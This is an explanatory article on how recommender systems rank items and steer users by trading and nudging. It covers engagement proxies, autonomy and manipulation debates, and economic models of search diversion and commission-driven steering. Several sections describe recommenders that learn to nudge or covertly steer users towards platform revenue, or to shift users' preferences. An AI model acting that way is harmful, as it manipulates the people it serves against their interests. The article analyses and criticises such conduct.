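# How recommender systems steer users through trading and nudging

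## How recommenders choose and whose goals they serve

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user and learns from the user's responses. The items may be videos, songs, news stories, products, posts, accounts to follow or advertisements. Recommenders fill the home pages of streaming services and online shops, social media feeds and the column of videos beside the one now playing. A large platform runs many of them at once. The computer scientist Elaine Rich built the first recommender, a program called Grundy that suggested books, in 1979. Grundy asked users questions and sorted them into types by their answers. Today's recommenders mostly rely on records of what people do rather than on questions.

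*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a recommender as an agent whose reward depends on the user's actions, such as clicks and purchases. Such an agent gains by steering users towards outcomes that increase its reward. It can steer by trading (offering options likely to benefit both sides) or by nudging (targeting the mental shortcuts people use when they choose). How much a recommender trades or nudges, and whether long use changes what people believe or want, depends first on how it picks items and what counts as success for it.

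### One request, step by step

A social media app has far too many items to examine each one closely for every user, so its software narrows them in stages. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common pattern from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove items that the platform bans. Candidate generation then cuts the rest to about 500 that might interest the user, such as recent posts from accounts they follow or items picked by a small, fast prediction model. At YouTube, according to Google, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. About ten items finally reach the screen.

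A larger model now predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The documentation that X (2026), formerly Twitter, released with the code for its "For You" feed lists fifteen such predictions, including the probabilities that the user will like a post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The model bases them on the user's past engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. X then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score, which predicted likes and reposts raise and predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of X's AI model in ranking posts remained unclear.

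A small calculation shows how much hangs on the weights. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniRec*, a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, use this formula as an illustration:

score = 1.5 × P(click) + 2.0 × P(like) + 3.0 × P(long view)

Two videos with invented probabilities show how the weights affect ranking. For the first, the model predicts a 30% chance of a click, 2% of a like and 10% of a long view, which gives a score of 0.79. For the second, it predicts 15%, 5% and 20%, which gives 0.925. The second video ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to click on it. If the company lowers the weight on long views from 3.0 to 1.0, the scores become 0.59 and 0.525, and the first video ranks higher. The company has changed the order without any change in the user's tastes or the model's predictions. Thorburn and colleagues report that platforms revise such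 weights regularly.

Platforms then reorder the posts to spread out those by the same author or on the same subject. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists monetisation alongside diversity and fairness among the aims of this last stage. A separate recommender picks and inserts the advertisements. The formulas also tend to include terms that mark down low-quality news or advertising farms, which is why Thorburn and colleagues say that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

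The platform then logs how the user responds, even if the user does nothing. At Kuaishou's shopping service, each item shown becomes one training example that pairs data about the user and the item with the user's response, according to *OneMall* (2026). But the log holds no responses to items that were never shown. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the ranking model on the shopping platform Taobao scores hundreds of candidates per request, many of which never reach the screen. Engineers use the log to retrain the model. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model for the Disney+ homepage that the company retrains frequently during the week on hundreds of millions of examples. The updated model picks the next items, and people's responses to them enter the next round of training. This cycle, in which recommendations shape behaviour and behaviour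 shapes later recommendations, is a feedback loop.

### Clicks in place of benefit

To serve its users well, a company would have to know how good each outcome was for the user, by the user's own preferences. This is called user utility, and *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) notes that platforms rarely have data on it. Platforms can ask users directly, as Kuaishou does with a one-tap question under the video, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those appearances draw a click, which is less than one answer in ten thousand views. Clicks and watch time are recorded without any effort from the user. They serve as proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for something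 a company cannot measure directly.

Engagement proxies do carry information about satisfaction. When Kuaishou's users answered "satisfied", their engagement with that video was above their own average, and when they answered "dissatisfied" it was below. But this evidence is limited, because the question appeared only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who left right away were never asked. The few who answered may also differ from the rest.

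Agreement on average also allows for classes of exceptions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people reply to a post because it angers them, click to find out what an item is, or keep watching out of temptation. When watch time is the measure, a long video can also earn a higher reward than a short one simply because it is long, as Kong and colleagues observe.

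Relevance to the user and likelihood of a click are therefore different targets, though Burr and colleagues complain that the technical literature often conflates them. Suppose someone wants to know whether tonight's football match is still on. They can learn the answer from the headline "Match postponed to Sunday" without clicking. They would have to click on "What the club has just announced about tonight" to find out, so a system scored on clicks will rank that headline higher. The same act can also mean different things on different services. Finding a link and leaving counts as a success for a search engine but a loss for a social feed.

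In *Better Feeds*, a report by academics and industry veterans, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) place user signals on a scale from impulsive (sharing a link unopened) to deliberative (bookmarking, filling out a survey). They argue that relying more on deliberative signals would bring feeds closer to what users aspire to, but concede that the sorting is rough, since a long comment may be an impulsive rant. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a model trained to predict behaviour will favour quick reactions because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. Her argument is theoretical, drawing on earlier findings, and does not establish how large this bias is on any particular platform.

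Attempts to fix one proxy for user satisfaction often end up relying on another. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the observation that a click does not prove satisfaction, but then cites a rise of about 7% in average viewing time on a short-video platform as evidence of success. The rise may reflect happier viewers, but viewing time would also rise if viewers found it harder to stop.

### How people choose

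Decision theory supplies the standard account of a good choice. Each option can lead to several outcomes; the chooser weighs the value of every outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. In the notation of Burr and colleagues, the expected utility of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, P is the probability of each and U its value to the chooser. Someone picking a film for the evening might give a new release a 60% chance of being a delight (worth 10) and a 40% chance of being a bore (worth −5). Its expected utility is 6 − 2 = 4, which beats an old favourite worth a certain 3. The formula keeps beliefs (P) apart from wants (U), so an influence on a person can work through either one.

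The same formula describes the software if U is replaced with the system objective, the quantity a company builds its recommender to maximise, such as clicks, watch time or revenue. For example, if an advertiser in an auction bids $2.00 per click and the user has a 1% chance of clicking, showing the advertisement is worth two cents to the platform. It loses to an advertisement with a $0.50 bid and a 6% chance of a click, which is worth three cents.

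People seldom calculate like this, because they have limited time, memory and information. The economist Herbert Simon called decision-making within these limits bounded rationality. For example, a shopper who needs a kettle compares four models out of hundreds. To cope, people rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that save effort and usually work, such as picking the busy restaurant in a strange town. A bias is the systematic error a heuristic produces when the conditions it relies on don't hold, as when the restaurant is busy because a tour coach has stopped outside.

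The way options are laid out also affects what people choose. This layout, called choice architecture, includes order, defaults, labels and timing, such as placing sweets beside the supermarket till. Every recommender involves choice architecture, whether or not its designers think of it that way, because some item has to come first and people pay more attention to the top of a list. Nobody can read a catalogue of millions, so a good shortlist helps a person with ten minutes to spare choose better than they would alone. But it also limits which options they see in that time.

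### Learning what works

A bandit algorithm handles the simplest form of the recommender's problem, which is to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and receive a reward after each try. The name comes from the "one-armed bandits" of casinos. Suppose a news site has three headlines for one article. The algorithm shows each to some readers, then sends more and more of the traffic to whichever draws the most clicks, which is called exploitation. It also keeps trying the others occasionally in case the early counts were misleading, which is called exploration. The algorithm can do all this without any information about why a headline works. Burr and colleagues stress that click feedback shows only that an item was rewarding enough to click, not why. If a plain headline and one that plays on curiosity draw equal numbers of clicks, the algorithm can't distinguish between them.

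Reinforcement learning extends the idea to sequences of choices. The software starts from a state (for a recommender, the user's history so far), takes an action (shows an item), receives a reward and arrives at a new state. Training adjusts its rule for picking actions to raise the total reward over the whole sequence. A music service might then play a song with a moderate chance of a like because listeners who hear it tend to stay another hour. Training can also favour items that steer the user, because any change in the user that raises later rewards counts in favour of the item that caused it, whereas a simple bandit that scores each choice by its immediate click gets no credit for such changes. Kong and colleagues cite several projects that use reinforcement learning to combine the predictions into a score, but many other rankers, including the one at Disney+, learn to predict the response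 to each title separately.

In either case, saying that a recommender "pursues an objective" means that its choices are shaped by their effect on a score. The software needs no intention or awareness for this to be true. Training keeps the adjustments that improve the score, and then the company tests rival versions on live users and keeps the one with the better figures. This process can produce odd results that nobody planned. Where the reward favours watch time, according to Kong and colleagues, a model can improve its score by promoting long videos as a group, without getting any better at predicting which long videos people prefer. Lerman calls this kind of mismatch between systems and users "functional, not intended".

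### Who has a stake

The people who set the objective do have intentions, and they answer to more than one party. Users want to find things quickly in a catalogue too large to browse. Moehring and colleagues explain that when people spend more time on a platform funded by advertising, it sells more advertisements and collects more data for targeting them, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. A subscription service needs people to renew. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, accordingly measures the value of recommendations to the firm by the extra engagement they generate. It suggests that higher retention should reflect a benefit to consumers, but it estimates the effect on choices, not that benefit.

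In their own reports, engineers also measure success by engagement. Khokher and colleagues credit their model with a rise of over 1% in Disney+'s key engagement metric and 0.5% in daily active users. In a nine-week test at Kuaishou, the *UniRec* system raised total watch time by 0.675% and active users by 0.189%. These figures are good evidence that ranking changes behaviour at scale, but much weaker evidence about whether users were glad of the change, since people return to a service out of habit as well as satisfaction.

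Creators and sellers gain an audience and sales, and they adapt to whatever they think the ranking rewards, for instance by urging followers to press "like". Advertisers reach the people most likely to respond. These interests often coincide with the user's, as when a shopper finds the right boots and the shop sells them. They can also conflict, as in an example from Burr and colleagues where the software must choose between a free video and a paid one. Computer scientists have tried to account for such conflicts in the objective the system optimises. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reviews designs that balance exposure for providers against relevance for consumers, or that protect the quality of recommendations from revenue goals. It also cites a finding that users' ideas of what recommenders aim for differ substantially from what the systems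 optimise.

Conversational assistants built on large language models now also recommend products and content, typically as a few suggestions in a written answer instead of a feed's ranked page. The same analysis applies to them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that maximises engagement, and extends this to any language model that optimises some measure of its interactions with users, such as their approval. Approval is also a proxy, since a user can approve of a confident suggestion for boots long before finding out whether they fit.

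## The framework of trading, nudging and changes to the user

Burr and colleagues treat the user and the recommender as two choosers, each trying to pick the action with the highest expected utility. They write the best action, a*, as

a* = argmax (a ∈ A) Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

where A is the set of available actions and "argmax" means the action for which the sum is largest. The sum is the expected utility, with P again standing for beliefs and U for wants. The recommender can raise its own total by changing some part of the user's calculation.

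### Where each influence acts

In coercion, the platform changes A, the set of options, by removing an option or attaching a condition to it, as when a viewer can't skip a promotional video or has to hand over personal data to use a service. Deception leaves the options unchanged but distorts the user's estimate of what each will bring. According to Burr and colleagues, someone who clicks on a link with a misleading description is still choosing rationally, but on false premises.

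They call every other influence persuasion and divide it into trading and nudging. In a trade, the system offers an option that benefits both sides, such as something the user would have struggled to find or a product at a discount. Nudging leaves the options and their payoffs largely unchanged. It acts on the "argmax" step, where the user picks the best option. People use shortcuts at this step, such as taking the first item or the one their friends liked, and a nudge makes the shortcut lead to a particular option.

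All four influences can work without changing the user's beliefs or wants. A second-order effect is a lasting change in P or U that comes from repeated interaction. Burr and colleagues expect such changes to be mostly side effects, because a system rewarded for today's click may still alter what the user believes or wants next month.

To trade, a recommender needs some estimate of what the user values. A hotel site can ask whether location or price matters more. A social network can infer people's interests from the stories they open, and the designers of a price comparison site can assume that everyone prefers the cheapest offer. When a platform knows little about one person, it can use data about other people, a method called collaborative filtering. If people who liked the same ten films as Ana also liked an eleventh, the recommender can suggest that film to her without any information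 about its plot. In each case the recommender uses its estimate of the user's utility as a means to its own reward, so it will serve the user only as far as doing so increases that reward.

### Three videos

An invented example shows how the influences differ. A platform has three videos, and the one the user would enjoy most earns the platform the least.

| Video | Worth to the user | Worth to the platform | Chance of being chosen from a plain list | Chance when C autoplays |
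|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without a recommender, the user has to search. She finds A, which is worth 8 to her, but searching takes time and effort worth 6 to her, so she is left with 2 and the platform earns 1. If the recommender shows her B, she gets 5 and the platform earns 3. Compared with searching, she gains 3 and the platform gains 2, so this is a trade. However, a recommender built only to serve her would have shown her A, and she would have gotten the full 8.

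The platform has no reason to show her A as long as B is better for her than searching, and whether it is depends on the cost of the search. If searching cost only 2, she would net 6 on her own and B would no longer be an improvement. If it cost 7, she would net 1, and even C would count as a trade, although it is the worst video for her and the best for the platform. Trading guarantees only that the user does better than she would have done otherwise, which is a weak guarantee when the catalogue is too large to search.

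Nudging needs a different set-up, in which the page lists all three videos and the user has nothing to search for. She usually picks A, so her expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8, and the platform's is 1.7. The platform then makes C play automatically unless she picks another video. All three videos are still one tap away, and their content and price haven't changed, but she now watches C half the time. Her expected value falls to 4.4 and the platform's rises to 2.9.

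Autoplay could also favour A. If that changed the chances to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the user's expected value would rise to 7.7, but the platform's would fall to 1.2. A nudge can therefore help the user, but a system that learns from the platform's reward would learn to favour C.

With the same videos, a false title could deceive the user into expecting 9 from C, so she chooses it and gets 2. The platform could coerce her by deleting A, so she chooses B and gets 5.

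### The choice of baseline

Whether autoplay harmed the user depends on the baseline, which is the situation without the influence. She is 2.4 worse off than with the plain list, but 2.4 better off than when searching alone, which netted her 2. A company can therefore truthfully report that people do better with its service than without it, even though its newest feature leaves them worse off than before. Similarly, an experiment that compares two versions of a feed measures a different effect from one that compares the feed with no feed.

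The baseline can also determine whether an offer is a trade or coercion. Suppose a film costs $5, or $4 for viewers who hand over their email address. If everyone paid $5 last week, the platform is offering a discount, which Burr and colleagues class as trading. If everyone paid $4, it has raised the price for viewers who withhold their address. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case about whether Facebook used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data. Regulators considered whether exploiting the fear of social isolation amounted to extortion or whether users were free to refuse. The answer depends partly on whether contact with friends is a benefit Facebook provides or something people would have had anyway.

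### When the user changes

Now suppose that weeks of autoplay give the user a taste for C, raising its worth to her from 2 to 9. Autoplay still lowers her expected value from 6.8 to 4.4 by her original tastes, but it raises her expected value from 7.5 with the plain list to 7.9 by her new tastes.

It is hard to say which tastes should count. If only the original ones do, every acquired taste is a loss, even a love of opera that began with a lucky recommendation. But a platform that counted only the later ones could justify any change that leaves people content with whatever earns it the most. Another option is to count the tastes the user would endorse on reflection, but clicks don't record that. The later user's 9 and the earlier user's 8 may not even be comparable, since they could be on different scales. Anyone who formally models changing preferences has to choose a standard before rating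 any recommender.

A recommender can change a user's beliefs without showing her any false statements. Burr and colleagues point out that a feed is never a representative sample of opinion, since the recommender selects what it expects the user to click. If nine out of ten posts in her feed support a policy that only half the public favours, she may wrongly conclude that nearly everyone agrees with it, even if every post is accurate.

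Some of these changes may reinforce themselves. When a recommender helps someone book a holiday, it meets the need and the interaction ends, which is negative feedback. Positive feedback occurs when each video increases the desire for another, or when a user's views shift towards the articles in her feed and her clicks then bring up more extreme ones. Burr and colleagues raise the possibility of behavioural addiction and compare apps to gambling machines, because pulling down to refresh the screen only sometimes brings a reward. They admit that the evidence available in 2018 could not settle the matter. One study they cite, for instance, adapted criteria for substance dependence and included only college students.

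People can also want conflicting things at the same moment. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Hensinger and colleagues paired the most-clicked stories from six news outlets with less popular stories from the same page and day. They trained a model on the titles and short descriptions to score how appealing a story looked to each outlet's audience, then used it to rank 33 British and American outlets. By this measure, BBC readers found the stories in the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* more appealing than the BBC's own.

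Burr and colleagues suggest that such readers aren't looking for tabloid stories but can't resist them when they appear. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers modelled the average reader's clicks on headlines and didn't test whether BBC readers would switch to a tabloid if offered one. Some may enjoy one light story among several serious ones.

Computer scientists have proposed building more uncertainty about a person's preferences into software, so that it acts more cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Burr and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a click might come from a fast, habitual decision or a slow, deliberate one, and greater caution would not settle which kind the system should follow.

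### Where the categories overlap

Almost every recommendation both trades and nudges. A ranked list of ten films saves the user from looking through thousands, which is the trade, and it nudges the user toward the first few because people tend to pick from the top. A researcher could separate the two effects by showing the same ten films in random order. Any change in what people pick would come from the order, and comparing the shuffled list with an unaided search would measure the value of the shortlist.

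Even this test leaves a difficulty. Someone who has learned that the top film on a list usually suits her has good reason to choose it. That habit starts to mislead her when the platform puts films that earn it more money at the top. If she can't detect the change, she will keep trusting the list.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge" in 2008, used it more narrowly than Burr and colleagues do. For them, a nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, and people must be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. They also meant it to help the chooser. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024) likewise say in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* that a nudge should make only beneficial decisions more likely. Burr and colleagues use the term for the same mechanism whether or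 not it benefits the user, so showing that a recommender nudges people does not show that it harms them.

The requirement that people can easily avoid a nudge also separates nudging from coercion. A user can stop an autoplaying video with one tap. But in the trading example, the user could reach A only through a search that reduced her payoff by 6, and if the platform made its search tool worse, A would be available to her in principle but not in practice. At some point, making an option harder to find has the same effect as removing it. Burr and colleagues don't say where that point lies.

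The boundary between deception and nudging is similarly unclear. A headline that leaves out the key fact makes no false claim, so it seems to be a nudge that plays on curiosity. But if readers expect something worth 8 and get something worth 2, they have misjudged the payoff, which is how Burr and colleagues define deception. A platform could check for this by asking readers beforehand what they expect and afterwards whether they got it.

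### Does nudging reduce autonomy?

Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy is the ability to govern one's own behaviour. Harry Frankfurt linked it to higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. On his view, someone who watches a fourth video while wishing she didn't want to isn't fully autonomous. Nudges look suspect on this view because they act on habits and associations before a person can consider whether the choice fits what she wants on reflection. Other philosophers focus on the real opportunities a person's surroundings offer. By their standard, a recommender may increase autonomy when it shows someone an option she didn't know about.

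Autonomy and benefit don't always go together, and Burr and colleagues distinguish four combinations:

- A nudge may promote autonomy and raise utility, by helping someone make an informed choice that turns out well.
- It may restrict autonomy and raise utility, as a good default does for people who never think about it.
- It may promote autonomy and lower utility, as when someone ignores valuable recommendations to browse the full catalogue.
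- It may reduce both.

Their example of a nudge that reduces both is one that coerces or deceives, but their own definition of nudging excludes coercion and deception. C's autoplay is a better example, if acting on a person's inertia restricts her autonomy at all.

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein argued that objecting to nudges in general makes no sense, because people always choose within some arrangement and the arrangement affects what they choose. An employer, for instance, can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require them to choose before they can continue. The first two are defaults, and even the forced question may favour whichever answer comes first. Sunstein also held that some nudges are ethically required, but he rejected nudges with illicit ends and said that officials owe the public transparency.

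Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, accepts that some choices need a default, since nobody can give every decision full attention. He denies that this makes nudging inevitable, arguing that many ways of presenting a choice lead to roughly the same results and that some framing effects shrink as people gain experience. He also cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. If that analysis is right, though, nudges are also a smaller threat to autonomy than their critics fear.

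Koralus mainly objects that Sunstein treats accidental and designed arrangements alike. Sunstein counts even "a full (and romantic) moon" as choice architecture. Koralus answers that one could just as well call the uncharted Amazon a garden and conclude that garden architecture is inevitable.

A platform has to put something first in a feed, but it can choose not to autoplay the video that earns it the most. Sunstein was also writing about officials who act for the public, and he named helping "powerful private groups" as an illicit end. His argument therefore does little to justify a company nudging users to increase its own revenue.

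Another defence of nudging is that some nudges make people think more. The philosopher Neil Levy calls these nudges to reason. Burr and colleagues imagine one that stops a user who is about to share an upsetting news story and encourages her to decide whether she trusts it. They also report Geoff Keeling's objection that such nudges still fail to treat people as capable of rational deliberation. One reply is that the pause gives the decision back to the user, whereas a default works best when she never thinks about it. In practice, the pause probably reduces sharing, so training would tend to remove it if sharing is part of the system objective.

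### Nudges that adapt to one person

A canteen manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for digital nudges that adapt to the individual and keep changing as new data comes in. Nallur and colleagues describe how a phone might produce one. The phone records how often its owner checks social media, how quickly she answers messages and which sites she visits, and the software infers her likely biases from these records. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tries ready-made nudges at different times of day and keeps the ones she responds to. It can also start with nudges that worked on similar people.

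Nallur and colleagues believe that such a system could identify the most effective nudge "with a high degree of accuracy", but they report no test of this in their position paper. They also acknowledge that researchers have no fixed method for finding out which biases a person has. The best evidence in Burr and colleagues' review comes from Matz and colleagues, who matched advertisements to personality traits in studies of 3.5 million people. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Because the researchers matched messages to broad traits such as extraversion, the results support tailoring in general more than continuous adaptation to one person.

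Koralus cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks, which have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who don't need the warning and dislike it. Sunstein defends personalisation by suggesting that AI could direct such nudges to the people they would help. Koralus replies that this would conflict with Sunstein's demand for transparency. Everyone can see a label on a bottle and argue about it, but if each person receives a different nudge, no one can tell what the others are seeing. He adds that people who always choose with the help of such a system get less practice at judging the options it leaves out, and may cope badly when circumstances change.

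Nallur and colleagues also worry about consent, because a person can't refuse an adaptation that software makes on its own. They recommend showing users when a system is nudging them, and cite research by Zimmermann and Renaud in which visible nudges worked as well as hidden ones. This is reassuring for honest designers, who can disclose their nudges without weakening them. It also suggests that a notice saying "we personalise your feed" would do little to protect users.

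### Is it manipulation?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, take three accounts of manipulation from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason, such as a subliminal message. Others define it as pressure too weak to count as coercion, or as trickery, like Iago's when he stokes Othello's jealousy. C's autoplay fits the first account, since it works through the user's inertia. It puts hardly any pressure on her, because she can stop it with a tap. Whether it is a trick depends on how much she understands about it.

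Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of this and couldn't easily become aware. They consider deception one form of manipulation. Nudges may or may not be manipulative under this definition. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, but placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness. They add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good.

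They put so much weight on secrecy because people can take a known influence into account when they decide. The finding that visible nudges still work casts some doubt on this, at least for habits that persist after people notice them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A recent paper on language models, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), still defines AI manipulation as covert steering, but towards an objective hidden from the user. This change matters for autoplay, where the user can see that C is about to start but not that the platform chose it because it pays 4.

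Intention is harder to establish, because a recommender can learn to autoplay C without any awareness of what it is doing. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* draws on a definition that does not require a mind. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. A reinforcement learning system that estimates how today's video affects next week's viewing comes closer to meeting the definition than a simple bandit that counts clicks. The company's staff may meet it more clearly than either system if they read the test results and decide to keep the feature.

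The same paper considers incentives separately from intent. For example, a recommender may have an incentive to make people more predictable, because predictable users are easier to satisfy by its own measure. An incentive shows only that manipulation would improve the system's score, so researchers still have to find out whether the system manipulates users. Some researchers also require harm before they call something manipulation, and judging harm again requires a baseline.

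Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation destroys autonomy. *Online Manipulation* (Susser et al., 2018) argues that it undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to decide. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that an online technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. One possible test would be to tell people afterwards why C started playing and ask whether they would make the same choice again. Someone who would happily watch it again has a weaker complaint than someone who feels tricked, although weeks of autoplay may have changed her answer by then.

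## Economic models of a recommender that trades with its users

A recommender can trade with a user without offering her the option that is best for her, as the platform did when it showed her video B instead of A. Economists have modelled similar decisions about what to offer by shops, travel sites, magazines and search engines, all of which earn more from some of their customers' choices than from others. Their models predict how far a profit-seeking recommender will depart from the user's interests and what might limit that departure.

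### Putting profit into the score

The simplest way to take profit into account is to add it to the ranking score:

score = user value + λ × margin

The margin is what the company earns if the user picks the item, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the company sets. Suppose a travel site has two hotels free on the user's dates. The first is worth 10 to her and pays the site a commission of 1. The second is worth 8 to her and pays 4. Their scores are 10 + λ and 8 + 4λ, so the second hotel ranks above the first only when λ is greater than 2/3, even though it is always worth less to her.

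If she would have netted only 5 by looking for a hotel on her own, both recommendations are trades, no matter how high the site sets λ.

Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, observe that academic research mostly aims to help users find relevant items, on the assumption that this also benefits the company in the long run, for instance by earning users' trust. They add that companies may instead build price- and profit-aware systems that balance helping users with making a profit. A company will keep λ low to preserve trust only if losing that trust would cost it enough.

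### What a returning user is worth

Suppose the site earns a fixed commission per visit and the user returns after each visit with the same probability. Then

lifetime income = commission / (1 − return probability)

If honest ranking brings her back with probability 0.9 after each visit, the site earns 1 on the first visit, 0.9 on average from the second, 0.81 from the third and so on, for a total of 10. Steering her to the second hotel earns 4 per visit, which also totals 10 if her return probability is 0.6. Steering therefore earns more as long as her return probability stays above 0.6. At 0.6 she makes 2.5 visits on average, compared with 10 under honest ranking, so the site can lose three quarters of her visits before steering earns less than honest ranking.

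Users are therefore protected only if many of them notice the steering and leave. Suppose users who notice return with probability 0.3, while the rest still return with probability 0.9. The site then earns 5.7 from each user who notices and 40 from each who doesn't, so steering pays unless seven in eight users notice.

Steering is hard to notice, partly because a guest who has a decent stay at the second hotel can't compare it with the first, where she never stayed. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) studies a monopolist that sells an experience good, a product whose worth buyers learn only by using it, and derives conditions under which the monopolist's personalised recommendations to buy reduce welfare.

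The risk of losing a user may not stop a travel site from steering her. If all the travel sites steer, she has nowhere better to go. If she travels so rarely that even honest ranking would bring her back only half the time, honest ranking earns the site 2 over her lifetime, while a single steered booking earns 4. The risk of losing users limits steering most for cheap, frequent choices that users can judge for themselves, such as songs, and least for rare and expensive ones.

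### Sending people the long way round

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models users' decision whether to use the platform. One platform gives consumers access to two shops. Each consumer prefers one of the shops but doesn't know which until she visits, while the platform already knows. Each visit takes effort, and consumers differ in how much. The platform publicly commits to an accuracy *a*, the probability that it sends a consumer to her preferred shop first. Search diversion means setting *a* below 1.

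The shops don't compete with each other, so someone who lands in the wrong one may buy something there and then go on to her favourite. For a consumer whose cost per visit, *c*, is too high for her to visit the less-liked shop for its own sake, following the advice is worth

H + (1 − a) × L − (2 − a) × c

where H is the value of a visit to her favourite shop and L the value of a visit to the other. Lower accuracy gives her a few accidental purchases and costs her extra trips. She stays away if the total is negative.

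Suppose, for illustration, that H is 0.8, L is 0.2, and the cost of a visit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. The platform earns 1 when someone visits her favourite shop and 4 when she visits the other. With perfect accuracy, 80% of people use the platform and it earns 1.6 per head of the population. If it sends people to a shop at random, it loses a quarter of its users, leaving 60% of the population, but its income rises by more than a third, to 2.2 per head. A consumer with a visit cost of 0.5 still uses the platform, although her benefit halves from 0.3 to 0.15.

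The result depends on how much each shop pays the platform. If the less-liked shop paid 0.5 instead of 4, perfect accuracy would earn 0.9 and random advice 0.8, so the platform would prefer to be accurate. Hagiu and Jullien expect the worst guidance where popular content earns little and unpopular content earns more. They give the example of fashion magazines, where readers mostly want the articles, most of the profit comes from advertisements, and the table of contents is hard to find. Supermarkets that put milk at the back of the store do so for the same reason.

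*Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011) also describes a motive for diversion that can partly help consumers. A shop visited only by its fans can charge high prices. If the platform also sends it people who like it less, the shop may have to lower its prices to sell to them, which makes up for some of the time that diversion wastes. The paper's other motive is the basic one of earning more per visit. An earlier draft had a third, which was to even out profits between popular and less popular shops so that both could afford the platform's fee.

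Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, conclude that platforms have weaker incentives to divert consumers when they charge them for access. A subscriber pays for the value she expects, so wasting her time reduces what the platform can charge. But the earlier paper shows that an access fee alone does not remove the incentive.

All of this assumes that people know how accurate the advice is. Suppose they can't observe its accuracy but reason correctly about the platform's motives. If they believed the accuracy was 0.9, the platform could lower it without losing traffic, since traffic depends on what people believe. They would foresee this and stop believing the figure. Hagiu and Jullien find that people who reason this way won't believe any accuracy better than a coin toss, so the platform in their model gains by publicly committing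 to a figure. Real users may be more trusting, in which case the platform keeps its traffic and the users bear the loss.

### How sellers respond

The hotels in the first example had fixed commissions, but real sellers can offer more to move up the list. Suppose value to the user is measured in dollars and the site sets λ at 2, so the two hotels score 12 and 16. The first hotel then offers the site another $5 per booking and raises its price by $5 to pay for it. Its value to the user falls from 10 to 5, but its score rises to 17, putting it first. The second hotel can respond in the same way. Whenever λ is above 1, each dollar that a seller takes from the guest and gives to the site raises the seller's score.

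Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, analyse a market where firms set both their prices and their commissions, and an informed intermediary considers both when deciding which firm to recommend. Steering raises commissions and consumer prices. Consumers benefit from the intermediary only if searching without it would be hard enough, much as in the example of the three videos. More competing firms also lead to higher prices, the reverse of the usual relationship, possibly because firms with more rivals offer higher commissions to win the recommendation and recover them from their customers. Adding sellers to a platform that steers may therefore not help its users.

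de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, show that bias can also work in the user's favour. They ask whether a seller's payoff and the consumer's payoff are congruent or conflicting, meaning roughly whether a change that earns the seller more from each customer also makes the customer better off. Prices are the obvious case of conflict, because a hotel that can count on the top place has less reason to keep its price down. They find that under conflict the favoured firm offers consumers a worse deal than its rival and bias harms them.

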